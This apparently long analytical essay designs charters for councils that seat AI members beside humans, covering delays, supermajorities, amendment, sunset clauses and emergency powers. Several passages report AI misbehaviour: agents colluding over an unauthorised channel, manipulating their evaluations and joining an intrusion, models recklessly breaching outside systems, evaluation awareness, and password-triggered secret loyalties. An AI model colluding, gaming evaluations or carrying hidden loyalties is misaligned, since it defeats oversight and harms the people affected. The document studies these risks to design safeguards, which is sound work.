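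| Setting the agenda | Keep a proposal from reaching a vote | Any three members, so that neither side controls the list |
| Interpreting the rules | Decide what the charter allows | A court |
| Carrying out decisions | Act, delay or refuse | Human staff, who may refuse only unlawful orders |
| Choosing members | Change future majorities | A parliament or an owner |
| Amending the charter | Reassign all the other powers | A parliament, or the council with a majority of its human members |

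The political economist Elinor Ostrom distinguished an institution's constitutional rules, which settle who has authority, from the operational rules for its daily work. Törnberg applies her distinction to AI agents. On a joint body, the AI members could have a majority in operational decisions while humans alone decided constitutional ones. Humans would lose some operational votes but could still change how the body was set up.

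The power to interpret the rules is easy to overlook. Benjamin Hoadly, an English bishop, told King George I in a 1717 sermon that whoever has absolute authority to interpret the laws is the real lawgiver. For example, if the humans can veto everything except "ordinary" decisions, whoever decides which decisions are ordinary also decides what the humans can veto.

The power to carry out decisions can work as an unofficial veto. If a human treasurer has to sign every payment, the treasurer can block a decision by not signing, even if the charter doesn't allow it. That check disappears if software makes the payment as soon as the vote closes. Some people would welcome the change, because a treasurer who ignores the council is also unaccountable.

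### One dispute and several ways to settle it

Suppose the nine-seat council runs a region's hospitals and votes on closing a small maternity ward. Its four AI members run on the same model and vote for closure because larger wards have better survival rates. One human agrees with them. The other four humans object that women in labour would have to travel for an hour. The closure passes by five votes to four, although four of the five humans oppose it.

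The simplest remedy is a rule that the existing policy stands whenever a majority of the human members object. This would keep the ward open, but it would also give the human majority a veto. It can also be unclear what the existing policy is. If the ward's funding runs out in March, doing nothing will close it, even though most of the human members objected to closing it. The charter would need to specify what happens to money and staff while a dispute is unresolved.

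A casting vote does not help here, because nine votes cannot tie. But if the one human who supports closure missed the meeting, four AI members would face four humans. The closure would normally fail for lack of a fifth vote, but it would pass without any human's support if an AI member chaired the meeting and had a casting vote. A casting vote settles disputes quickly, but it does so by deciding in advance which side wins a tie.

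### Delay in place of a veto

A suspensive veto lets its holders delay a decision but not stop it for good. Britain's unelected upper chamber, the House of Lords, has had this power since the Parliament Act 1911. According to the Institute for Government, a British think tank, the Act took away the Lords' veto over most bills after they had blocked the "People's Budget" of 1909. They could still delay a bill for two years, spread over three sessions of parliament. The Parliament Act 1949 cut this to one year and two sessions. The elected House of Commons must now pass the bill in two successive sessions and send it to the Lords at least a month before each session ends. If the Lords reject it both times, it can become law without their consent.

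Governments have rarely needed the whole procedure. According to UK Parliament, they used it twice in 1914, for Irish self-government and the Welsh church, and once in 1949. UK Parliament's *Legislation affecting the House of Lords* lists four more Acts since then, most recently the 2004 ban on hunting with dogs. The power to delay bills matters more than these few cases suggest, because a government that wants its bill this year may accept changes to avoid waiting.

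Any three humans on the council could have the right to delay a decision for six months, after which five votes would pass it. The ward would stay open during the delay, and the four objectors could use the time to win over the fifth human, which would defeat the closure. Waiting alone would probably not change the AI members' votes, but the objectors could also collect facts that might, such as how often snow blocks the road to the larger hospital.

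A delay can become a veto if the decision would then come too late to matter. Six months would be enough to stop the purchase of this winter's flu vaccine. The length of the delay should therefore depend on the subject, as it does in Britain, where the Lords can hold up a bill for only one month if it deals solely with taxes and spending.

As the Institute for Government explains the British system, the Lords may ask the Commons to think again, but the Commons should prevail in the end because voters elected it. By that reasoning, the council's human members should have the last word and its AI members only a suspensive veto, because the humans have the better claim to speak for voters. The council would instead let the humans only delay decisions, which needs another justification, such as a record of better decisions by the AI members.

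The Lords kept a full veto over any bill that would extend the life of a parliament beyond five years. Without that exception, a majority in the Commons could put off the election that might remove it. The council could copy the exception. The humans could then only delay a decision to close a ward, but they could block a decision to lengthen the AI members' terms or add more AI members.

### Outsiders and larger majorities

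The council could also refer the dispute to somebody else. A court can decide whether the council had the power to close the ward and whether it consulted the people affected, but judges will not usually decide whether survival rates matter more than travel times. A parliament can decide that question, though it may take months, and its largest party may have promised to save money on hospitals.

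A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly chosen people who hear evidence and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017. Its recommendations went to parliament, and in 2018 a referendum removed the constitutional ban. An assembly suits a conflict of values such as the one over the ward, but somebody has to prepare the evidence, and if the council's AI members do it, they will influence the result a second time.

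If a referral to the outsiders needs a majority vote of the council, the four outvoted humans cannot get one. If any three humans can demand a referral and the outsiders' decision is binding, the humans still have no veto of their own, but the outsiders can override the council.

Another solution is to let a larger majority overrule the objectors, as the US Congress can overrule a president's veto with two-thirds of each chamber. The council might require six votes for any proposal to which at least three humans object. The proposal to close the ward has only five votes, so the ward stays open unless one of the four objectors changes sides. If only three humans had objected, the AI members and the other two humans would have had the six votes needed to close it. Six is the only threshold that makes the humans harder to overrule without giving a majority of them a veto, because seven would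 let any three humans block every proposal. The five humans can still pass a proposal without an AI member's vote, which they couldn't do if every proposal needed six.

### Control without a seat

These procedures settle disputes between members, but a person can control an AI member's vote without belonging to the council. Whoever trains the model shapes its votes on every subject, and whoever updates it can change them after its appointment. Whoever writes its instructions can tell it to prefer large hospitals. The organisation whose computers run the model can alter the papers before the model reads them, disconnect it, or run a different model under the same name.

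If one company controls all four AI members of the nine-seat council, it has the 75% of the voting power that they hold as a bloc, and it needs only one human ally to pass a proposal. If an AI system that the company also controls takes over a human seat, the company needs no ally. The minutes would then show five AI members outvoting four humans, although the head of the company had decided every question. A council that gave up the human veto to avoid human self-interest could therefore end up controlled by one person whom the others cannot stop.

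*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how something similar could happen to a whole state. Like Anthropic's constitution, it warns that AI systems could replace the people whose refusal can stop a coup. It focuses on three dangers. A leader could openly deploy AI systems loyal to the leader personally. A developer could give a system a secret loyalty, which might pass to later models that the system helps to build. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems much more capable than anyone else's.

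Each of these dangers could arise on a smaller scale in a council. If managers run an AI director, as Samruk-Kazyna's management runs SKAI, they could tell it how to vote. A model secretly loyal to its maker might vote sensibly for years and favour the maker only when a large contract came up. A human member with private access to a stronger model could use it to write proposals whose effects the other members could not work out before the vote.

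The argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* depends on future AI systems being able to replace much of an army or a government. Capturing a council would take far less capability, because the model would only have to vote as its operator wished. Davidson and colleagues propose countermeasures that would also help a council. Developers would forbid their models to assist with coups, auditors would search models for secret loyalties, and several institutions would share access to the most capable systems.

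In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected to treating human and AI takeovers simply as alternatives, because a human's coup attempt could make it easier for misaligned AI systems to take power for themselves. The person attempting the coup has to trust AI systems to seize power and cannot easily use other people to control them at the same time. An operator who used AI members to sideline the humans on a council would run the same risk, because those humans would be the most likely to notice if the AI members stopped following instructions.

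AI systems can also act together without being told to. In July 2026 OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests with about 1,200 AI agents meant to work in isolation. As Törnberg recounts, the agents found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and began trying to manipulate their own evaluations. About 700 of them took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face. AI members that shared a host might form a bloc that the charter does not provide for and the operator did not intend. The host should therefore keep them apart except in discussions that the council records.

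### Terms, updates and hosting

A fixed term lets a council replace an AI member without proving that anything is wrong with it. If the four AI seats fall vacant in different years, no single round of appointments can replace them all. Törnberg recommends tying authority to demonstrated performance rather than granting it permanently to any agent, but warns that performance measures can reward conformity and that promotion based on past results can concentrate power among those who already judge others.

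Who appoints members probably matters more than how long they serve. If the council chooses by majority vote, the AI bloc and one human can pick every successor. A parliament, an owner or the human members alone could choose instead.

The council could insist that the model stay frozen during the term, with no changes to its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. An inspector can check this with a hash, a short code computed from the weights file that will almost certainly differ if anyone has altered the file. The hash only shows that the stored file is unchanged, so the inspector must also confirm that the host is running that file and that the model's instructions are unchanged. One new line telling the model to put cost above travel time could change its vote on the ward.

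A frozen model is also easier to manipulate. Anyone who has a copy can privately test a hundred wordings of a proposal and submit one it approves. Human members change their minds, talk to each other and remember who misled them last year, so nobody can test proposals against them in the same way. The council could reduce the problem by keeping the model and its instructions confidential, but this would make outside scrutiny harder.

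The charter could treat an update as a new appointment, so that the old version keeps its seat until somebody approves the new one. Reviewers could give both versions the council's last 200 proposals and closely read the ones on which their votes differ. If there were twelve such proposals, a few people could study them in a day or two and would learn more than they would from the operator's description of the update. The test should include some unpublished cases, so that the operator cannot train the new version to repeat the old answers.

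If the old version has a dangerous fault, the council may have to suspend it before a replacement is ready. If the council suspended all four AI members and kept the threshold at five, the humans could act only unanimously, so each would have a veto. The charter could avoid this by lowering the threshold to three during the suspension.

Independent hosting divides the operator's power. A public agency could run the models on its own computers, without giving their developers access, and a separate office could write the instructions. The developer could not change a vote after handing over the model, though any loyalty built in beforehand would remain. Developers of the strongest models rarely hand over the weights, so a council might have to use a model whose weights are public, and anyone could rehearse on their own copy of it.

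Dividing control of the AI members among several institutions makes it easier for each to blame the others. Törnberg argues that accountability for AI agents has to rest on identifiable people or organisations, supported by records of what the agents did and where the models came from. If different institutions develop the AI members, host them and write their instructions, the council's charter would have to state which one is accountable for a bad vote.

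### Why candidates are hard to vet

Tests show only how a candidate AI behaves while it is being tested, and recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the institute's pre-deployment tests. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

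A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic's audits looked for an effect on behaviour, using tools that read a model's internal states. A judge model found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and that this influenced a real choice, in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changes, or in which direction. Somebody appointing an AI member would need that estimate, because a model's awareness of a test is a problem only if it changes how the model votes.

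OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a case in which models that often reasoned about what evaluators wanted respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The gap seems to be partly due to what a model believes the test is for. The models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. If the same is true of voting, tests could help a council choose between candidate models, but they would not establish how often the chosen model will misbehave.

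OpenAI also warns that a new model may easily recognise a scenario as artificial even if it seemed realistic to the previous model. Approval of one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, even if the operator calls the update minor. The reviewers would need new tests as well as new results.

Some behaviour may be impossible to test for. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) point out in *AGI and Lock-in* that a model could misbehave only when it receives an input that is easy to recognise but extremely hard to produce, such as the prime factors of a very large number. A developer who had multiplied two primes to make that number would know the factors and could use them as a password to activate a secret loyalty. No tester would enter them by chance. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a model whenever it receives a kind of input that nobody could test, or inspecting its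 internal workings, though the tools for inspection may not be good enough.

A council could have an AI candidate vote on real proposals for a year without counting its votes. Real proposals contain fewer signs of a test than invented ones, but a year of routine business might not include a vote important enough to reveal a hidden aim.

### Amending the charter

Whoever can amend the charter can remove every protection in it. The British House of Commons, for example, used its power to overrule the Lords to make overruling them easier. In 1947 it passed a bill to shorten the time the Lords could delay legislation. The Lords opposed it, but it became law in December 1949 under the procedure in the 1911 Act, as the Hansard Society, a British charity that studies parliament, explains. Opponents of the hunting ban later challenged the 1949 Act's validity in *Jackson v Attorney General*. The judges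 of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the Act in 2005, according to UK Parliament.

If five votes can amend the nine-seat council's charter, the AI bloc and one human can abolish the humans' right to delay decisions, much as the House of Commons reduced the House of Lords' power to delay bills. To prevent this, the charter could require the consent of three human members, or of parliament, for any change to the humans' powers. The same requirement would have to cover changes to the amendment rule, or the same five votes could first repeal the requirement and then abolish the right to delay.

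A charter's meaning usually changes even if nobody amends the text, because new judges read old words differently. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could prevent this. Suppose the hospital council's charter promises "reasonable access" to care, and its drafters store an AI system that has learned what they meant. Fifty years later, somebody starts the system in its original state, unaffected by later arguments, explains the dispute over a ward and asks for a ruling. Error correction keeps the stored file exact, and copies in many places protect it from fires and earthquakes. Several copies can receive the facts in different orders and compare their conclusions, which limits the influence of whoever presents the case.

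The argument in *AGI and Lock-in* covers far more than councils and assumes AI systems that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. If an institution run by such systems also had uncontested military and economic power, Finnveden and colleagues think it could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim this is feasible, not that it is likely, and they admit they cannot rule out every source of drift.

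More fundamentally, nobody yet knows how to give an AI system exactly the aims its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues accept this, but they think a simpler version of the problem, limited to systems of roughly human ability, can probably be solved with enough time and investment. They do not predict whether anyone will solve it. Until someone does, an AI interpreter might faithfully preserve a misunderstanding of what the drafters meant.

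The drafters may also not have agreed on a single meaning. People often settle on a phrase such as "reasonable access" because they can't agree on a specific distance. An AI interpreter that always gave a definite answer would settle a question the drafters had left to later generations, and its answer would depend on who trained it.

To rule on a dispute fifty years later, the stored system has to learn about medicine and transport that did not exist when its makers trained it, and its ruling could depend on which summary it reads. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution determined to avoid change could refuse to consider arguments that unsettle its interpreters, or even halt technological progress. That might keep the charter's meaning stable, but it would do so by preventing the council from discovering that the charter was wrong.

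An interpreter also needs people or machines to obey it. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten tried to end the worship of every god but one and put up monuments meant to last for ever. After he died, the old religion returned and people demolished many of the monuments. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that better means of enforcement might have changed the outcome. An ordinary joint body has no army, and a parliament could dissolve it whatever its interpreter ruled. The danger is greater if the body controls the police or if no outside override exists.

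Some things may be worth protecting from change for a very long time, such as basic rights or the public's power to vote a government out. Finnveden and colleagues see a case for institutions that can be changed only in a few approved ways, such as by democratic vote. A council following this approach would use an AI interpreter to protect the amendment procedure while leaving "reasonable access" open to revision.

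A sunset clause is a simpler protection, because the power ends on a set date unless somebody renews it. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living and that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, when about half the adults alive at its passage would have died. Madison replied that regular expiry would deprive a government of the respect that comes with age and set off a struggle each time over property that depended on the old laws.

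A narrower clause would avoid most of Madison's difficulties. Only the AI members' votes and the AI interpreter's authority would expire, perhaps after four years, and the human members would carry on by majority vote. The AI members must not be able to renew their own powers, as five of them could by simple majority on a council with four humans. If renewal requires the votes of three of the four humans, the humans can take back control by doing nothing, whereas their four votes alone could never win it back. A fixed date also leaves little to interpret, unlike a phrase such as "until no longer necessary".

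Under that rule, two humans could end a useful arrangement, or threaten to end it unless they got a favour. Members might also renew out of habit, a familiar problem with emergency powers. They can let the AI members' authority lapse only if people can still do the work. After ten years in which AI members have approved every purchase, a hospital council may have nobody left who knows the suppliers. The charter could require the human members to run the council alone for one month a year, so that they find out what they have forgotten before the AI members' authority is next due to lapse.

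## How should emergency powers be assigned?

Delays, referrals and larger majorities all take time, so a charter also needs rules for emergencies that require a quick decision. Most national constitutions give someone extra powers during an emergency. An official who declares the emergency, uses the powers and decides when it is over can keep those powers indefinitely. The standard remedy is to give these three roles to different people.

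No known joint body has emergency powers, so the evidence comes from the history of governments, statistical comparisons of countries, a blockchain organisation with an eight-person emergency council, and the behaviour of AI models in simulated crises and security tests.

Voigt (2021), in *Contracting for Catastrophe*, lists six questions that rules for emergencies have to settle. Governments have answered them in very different ways:

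| Question | Examples |
|---|---|
| Which events qualify? | War, revolt, terrorism, natural disaster |
| What extra powers follow? | Suspending rights, ruling by decree, dissolving parliament |
| Who declares the emergency? | In Kazakhstan, the president alone; in Liberia, the president with the approval of both chambers of parliament |
| Who ends it? | In ancient Rome nobody had to, because the term ran out |
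| Who checks that officials act lawfully? | Courts under British martial law, parliament under the French state of siege |
| Who uses the powers? | Usually the head of government; under the French state of siege, largely the army |

On a joint body, having different members declare an emergency, respond to it and extend it may not make their decisions independent. Suppose one AI member reports that a hospital's computers are under attack, a second takes over the network to defend it, and a third reports a week later that the attack is continuing. If all three run on the same model, a single error could start the emergency, misdirect the response and prolong it, and if they share an operator, a single instruction could do the same.

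### The Roman dictator and later models

The Roman Republic separated declaring an emergency from exercising emergency powers more strictly than most modern states do. Only the Senate could declare an emergency. The two consuls, who governed in normal times, then appointed someone other than themselves as dictator for at most six months. During that term no other magistrate could veto the dictator's decisions.

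*Kriisihallinnon poliittinen teoria*, a Finnish work on the political theory of crisis government, counts about ninety Roman dictators between 501 and 202 BCE, or about one every three years. The office then stood empty for more than a century, until Sulla took it in 82 BCE after winning a civil war. His dictatorship had no time limit and included the power to change the constitution. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BCE. Both men's armies had defeated their rivals, so nobody could enforce the usual six-month limit.

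A time limit on emergency powers should be easier to enforce against an AI system than against a human, because the operator can withdraw the system's access when the term ends. But the limit is then only as reliable as the operator. If the operator gains from the emergency, somebody else needs to control the system's access.

The political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, as summarised by Voigt, distinguish two modern approaches. In the neo-Roman model, the constitution contains a second set of rules for emergencies, which usually gives an elected president extraordinary powers until the emergency ends. Germany's Weimar Republic and present-day France are examples. Unlike a Roman dictator, the president already belongs to the government and stays in office afterwards. In the legislative model, parliament passes ordinary statutes to deal with the threat, as the US Congress did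 with the PATRIOT Act. Nobody becomes a dictator, but the new powers can outlast the emergency.

Suppose five members of the nine-seat council vote to let the AI members buy drugs without a council vote during a shortage. If this is an ordinary resolution, cancelling it would take another five votes. The five human members could cancel it together, but not if one of them sided with the AI bloc. If the charter instead limits the power to 60 days, it would end without a vote.

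A council should have emergency rules, and they should make an emergency hard to declare. One objection to writing any such rules is that nobody can foresee what an emergency will require, as the German jurist Carl Schmitt argued. Voigt replies that both citizens and politicians overreact to rare threats, and that limits agreed in calmer times protect them from their own panic. Voigt's research with Christian Bjørnskov gives this some support. Other things being equal, countries without emergency provisions in their constitutions were more likely to declare an emergency. Among countries with such provisions, those that made emergencies easier to declare had more of them.

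### Renewals that need larger majorities

The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a "supermajoritarian escalator" for prolonging an emergency. A simple majority of parliament is enough at first, but later renewals need 60%, then 70%, then 80%, so an ever smaller minority can end the emergency.

On the nine-seat council, successive renewals could require five, six, seven and eight votes. The last two columns of the table below use invented figures. They assume that each human, and the AI bloc as a whole, votes independently and supports a justified renewal 90% of the time and an unjustified one 30% of the time.

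| Votes needed | Humans a united AI bloc must win | AI members five united humans must win | Justified renewals that pass | Unjustified renewals that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 96% | 25% |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 90% | 14% |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 89% | 5% |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 83% | 1% |

Under these assumptions, the escalator removes most unjustified renewals and loses relatively few justified ones. It also gives the humans a growing veto over the emergency, whereas they can block ordinary decisions only when all five agree. When renewal requires seven votes, any three humans can end the emergency. At the last stage, when it requires eight, any two humans can end it, and so can any two AI members.

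The escalator works only if the emergency lapses when a renewal fails. If the emergency continued until the body voted to end it, raising the threshold could make it permanent. A majority could also let an emergency lapse and declare a new one the next day, which would reset the threshold to five. The charter could prevent this by treating any declaration about the same event within a year as a renewal.

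On a council with four humans and five AI members, the AI members could pass a first renewal on their own if it required only five votes, so the series of thresholds would have to start at six.

Some emergencies last a long time. If each renewal ran for two months, the council would need eight votes six months after the first renewal, and the Covid-19 pandemic lasted much longer than that. Two members could then end measures that the other seven thought necessary, or demand a favour in return for their votes. But by then the council could debate ordinary rules properly and pass them with five votes, which is what Ackerman's escalator pushes a legislature to do.

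### Do emergencies damage democracy?

Democracies were 75% more likely to erode while under a state of emergency, according to *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), a study of 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. If a democracy had a 4% chance of eroding in an ordinary year, for example, a 75% increase would raise it to 7%. The measure of erosion comes from the V-Dem Institute, which collects the judgements of more than 3,000 experts on individual countries. In a 2019 article for Good Authority, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency*, Lührmann and Rooney count 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown and explain that their comparison accounts for other influences, such as economic development and inequality.

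It is less certain that the emergencies caused the erosion. A leader who already intends to weaken parliament has a reason to declare an emergency, and a coup attempt or a revolt can damage a democracy whatever the government does. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), an earlier version of the study, describes emergencies as a potential symptom of serious trouble in a democracy, and says they may also speed up its decline. That version put the increase at 59% for the same number of democracies over the same years, so the size of the estimated effect depends a good deal on the method of analysis.

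The risk of abuse seems to depend on the kind of emergency. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz examined established democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found that emergencies over domestic events caused by people were linked to democratic decline, while those over natural disasters were not. Abuse was less likely where the highest court was independent and opposition parties could investigate the government. These findings fit better with leaders using political conflict as a pretext than with emergency powers always doing harm by themselves, although such conflict may also do damage of its own. A joint body could reduce the risk by limiting emergencies to events that outsiders can confirm, such as a flood or a power cut, and never allowing one over a dispute among its own members.

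Even after natural disasters, extra powers have not clearly helped. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) compared disaster deaths in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, adjusting for the number of people each disaster affected. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 for the emergency powers it gives the executive. Countries with stronger powers had more deaths, and their estimate implies about 16% more for a score one standard deviation higher. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the effect.

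Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters to increase their own power, and they treat the estimates as evidence of cause and effect. But they also found that the link between strong powers and deaths was no different when a government had actually declared an emergency, which makes their interpretation less convincing. If using the powers caused deaths, one would expect a difference, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. Countries whose constitutions give the executive sweeping powers may instead be worse governed in ways the comparison doesn't account for.

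Governments also break their own emergency rules. A chapter of *State of Emergency (2024)* classifies 115 of 853 emergency declarations, or 13%, as unlawful. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to break their constitutions. But in *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more common among democracies. Countries with a better rule of law were also at higher risk of declaring one. A body with a good record in normal times may therefore still break its own emergency rules.

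Somebody also has to be able to end an emergency in practice. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, declared martial law in December 2024 and ordered the army to seize the parliament building. Parliament can demand an end to martial law under the constitution, but its members first had to get inside and vote. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* attributes the failure of martial law to public protest, the efforts of parliamentary staff and some hesitation within the security forces. If an AI system with emergency powers controlled the doors, the network and the voting software, a council's members might be unable to meet, so the means of ending the emergency have to be outside the system's control.

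These studies concern governments with police and armies, which a hospital council does not have. They are most relevant to joint bodies that governments might create to exercise public power, and much less relevant to a company's investment committee.

### Powers to stop and powers to act

An emergency power can be a power to stop things, such as cancelling a payment, or a power to act, such as spending money or moving patients. Stopping is usually safer. Someone who can only cancel a payment cannot send the money elsewhere, and the council can approve the payment again if cancelling it was a mistake. A power to act allows many more mistakes, some of them permanent. This is a reason to let AI members stop things quickly, where the argument for relying on their speed is strongest, and to restrict the actions they may take on their own.

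Stopping a process is dangerous when people depend on it. A power grid has to match supply and demand constantly. If an AI member disconnects a power station because it suspects an intruder, the remaining stations have to make up the difference, and if they cannot, they may shut down too. Disconnecting some customers reduces demand and can save the grid. The American and Canadian task force that investigated the blackout of August 2003, which affected about 50 million people, concluded that cutting off some customers in northern Ohio in time could have prevented it. An AI member with the power to stop things on a grid could therefore cause a blackout or prevent one, depending on what it disconnected.

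Before giving an AI member the power to stop a process, the people who write the charter should ask what would happen over the next few hours if the process stopped. An AI member can safely have this power if stopping would only delay a supplier's payment, but if patients would lose their oxygen, stopping needs the same controls as any other action. Engineers can also list permitted steps in advance, including which customers to disconnect first, so that an AI member chooses among measures people have already examined.

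Someone who can cancel every decision can also gain control of the council by blocking all decisions until it does what they want.

### A council that can only cancel

The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which provides readable names for blockchain accounts, gives an emergency council a limited power to stop proposals. Holders of ENS tokens vote on proposals, and software carries out the ones that pass, so anyone who acquired enough tokens could vote to send themselves the treasury. When alextnetto.eth proposed the council in *Security Council*, the cost of such an attack had fallen below the value of the treasury. At one point in 2023, an attacker could have made up to three times what they spent.

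Under the rules in force since July 2026, a successful proposal waits two days before it takes effect, and five of the council's eight members can cancel it in that time. According to ENS (2026), the council cannot make or change proposals or move money. It may act only under listed conditions, such as fraud, bribery or a breach of the organisation's constitution, and not over ordinary disagreements about budgets or policy. The software checks only that five members have signed, so these limits depend on agreements the members have signed and on a procedure for removing members.

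The earlier council needed four signatures. As alextnetto.eth explains, a higher threshold makes it harder to act in time, and a lower one lets an attacker succeed by compromising fewer members. An attacker who captured the council could cancel every proposal, including any to remove the council. A time limit protects against this. After two years, anyone can run a function that ends the council's power, unless the token holders have voted to extend it. ENS DAO's *Renewal of the Security Council* (2026) describes another precaution. The earlier council's members were chosen so that no four lived under the same legal system, which meant that no single government could force a cancellation. A joint body could apply the same idea to operators, so that no one company runs enough AI members to use an emergency power.

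The time limit caused its own difficulties in 2026. ENS DAO's *Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)* (2026) records that a first proposal to renew the council failed by 3.86 million votes to 1.14 million. The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council Weeks After Founder Blocked Renewal* (2026) reports that Nick Johnson, a co-founder, voted against it with an estimated 3.26 million votes, about half of all the votes that token holders had delegated. Without Johnson's votes, it would have passed by roughly two to one. Johnson wanted a council, but not with the proposed members. The organisation then elected a new council that included Johnson, who also wrote the proposal that put it into effect. Johnson justified the quick vote on this proposal by pointing out that the old council's power was about to expire. One delegate complained that the vote was too quick, and Johnson replied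 that the proposal added nothing to what voters had already approved.

An expiry date gives bargaining power to whoever can block the renewal. On the nine-seat council, an AI bloc that could block renewal might hold out for different members or wider powers. Starting the renewal vote several months early would leave time to reject such demands and vote again.

The ENS council's powers also grew. *Enable Root and Registrar Security Controllers*, another proposal by Johnson (nick.eth), gave the earlier council two more powers to disable parts of the naming system, because a vote of the token holders takes at least nine days. These powers have no expiry date, and ending them takes a separate vote. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency mechanisms tend to become normal and expand, and this one expanded even though it was deliberately narrow. A charter could require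 any added emergency power to expire on the same day as the existing ones.

### The "Cincinnatus Token"

Lucas Assis, an independent researcher in Brazil, has proposed adapting the Roman dictatorship for a world with advanced AI. He published the proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, and nobody is known to have tested it. Two governing bodies would have to approve an emergency, each by a two-thirds majority. Software would then pick one "Warden" at random from a sealed list of 7 to 20 candidates, including at least one AI system if any was eligible. The Warden would receive a cryptographic key that gave them authority for exactly 72 hours. The key is called the Cincinnatus Token, after a Roman who gave up the dictatorship and returned to farming. The Warden could not change the charter, extend the term or give orders that outlasted it, and would face an inquiry within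 a day of the term ending.

The random choice is a strength because somebody who had bribed one candidate on a list of 20 would have only a 5% chance of controlling the emergency. That chance would be higher if several candidates were copies of one model. The two-thirds majorities guard against a casual declaration of emergency, but assembling them might take longer than an urgent threat allows.

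Everyone who votes for the emergency would give up their post until its outcome is clear. Assis intends this to discourage careless votes, but it would also discourage justified ones. It could distort the inquiry too, because one of the two bodies that must approve the emergency is the tribunal that later judges the Warden. If at least two-thirds of its members had stepped aside, the remaining judges would mostly be people who had opposed the emergency from the start.

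Cryptography can disable a key, but it cannot refill a reservoir that the Warden has already emptied. This counts against Assis's claim that the design's cryptographic limits make the Warden's virtue irrelevant. Another article of the framework would prevent much of this damage by blocking any act that nobody can undo at a reasonable cost, but it could also forbid what an emergency requires, such as flooding farmland to save a town. Assis's claim also conflicts with his own account of Rome, in which the dictatorship failed when civic virtue decayed.

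The proposal does not specify how severe a threat must be to justify declaring an emergency. Assis acknowledges this and says that whether the mechanism works in practice will depend on those thresholds.

### How AI models behave in crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three language models lead opposing nuclear-armed states through 21 simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in or withdrew, even when it was losing; at most, it reduced the level of violence. Real emergencies usually come with deadlines, and one of the models, GPT-5.2, escalated sharply as a known deadline approached, though it was fairly restrained in games without a fixed end.

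These results are a weak basis for a forecast because they come from only 21 games, and newer models have replaced all three that were tested. The models also chose from a set list of moves that included nuclear strikes, in a contest over who would win, so they may have treated it as the game it was. Human players also escalate in war games, so the results need a human comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) made one in a different scenario, giving language models and national security experts the same fictional conflict between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed on strategy but differed considerably in the particular actions they chose.

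Models do not always act more carefully when the situation is real. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error gave them internet access. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. The incidents show that a model can keep accepting a false description of its situation while evidence against it accumulates. A correctly informed model might not behave the same way.

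An AI member might mistake a real emergency for a test. Recent models already suspect that many evaluations are artificial, and a message that the water supply has failed and the council has ten minutes to decide looks more like an invented scenario than a routine purchase does. The AI might then dismiss the emergency, or take risks that it would avoid if it believed the danger was real. It might also mistake a drill for a real attack. Nobody has measured how often any of these errors would happen on a council.

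### Should AI members be able to declare an emergency?

Even an accurate AI member could raise mostly false alarms, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose there is an emergency on one day in a thousand, and an AI member detects 99% of them but raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. Only about 9% of its alarms would be real, so if every alarm gave somebody extra powers, most of those transfers would be mistakes.

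If two AI members both had to raise the alarm and their errors were independent, about 91% of joint alarms would be real. If they ran on the same model and always erred together, the figure would stay at 9%. Models from different companies would fall somewhere in between, because their errors are partly correlated. A second source of information may be worth more than a second model. A human engineer who can inspect the pumping station in person is unlikely to share the AI members' mistake.

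False alarms do less harm if an alarm can only pause something. A hospital council could let any two AI members freeze a suspicious payment or software update for twelve hours, except on listed systems that must never be stopped. Declaring an emergency would require the agreement of three of the five human members, or a decision by a public official outside the council. The emergency powers would go to a person or an AI system that had no part in the declaration and does not share a model or an operator with the members who raised the alarm. The powers would lapse after a week unless the council met the rising thresholds for renewing them. Humans would decide whether an emergency begins, but would still have no majority veto over ordinary decisions.

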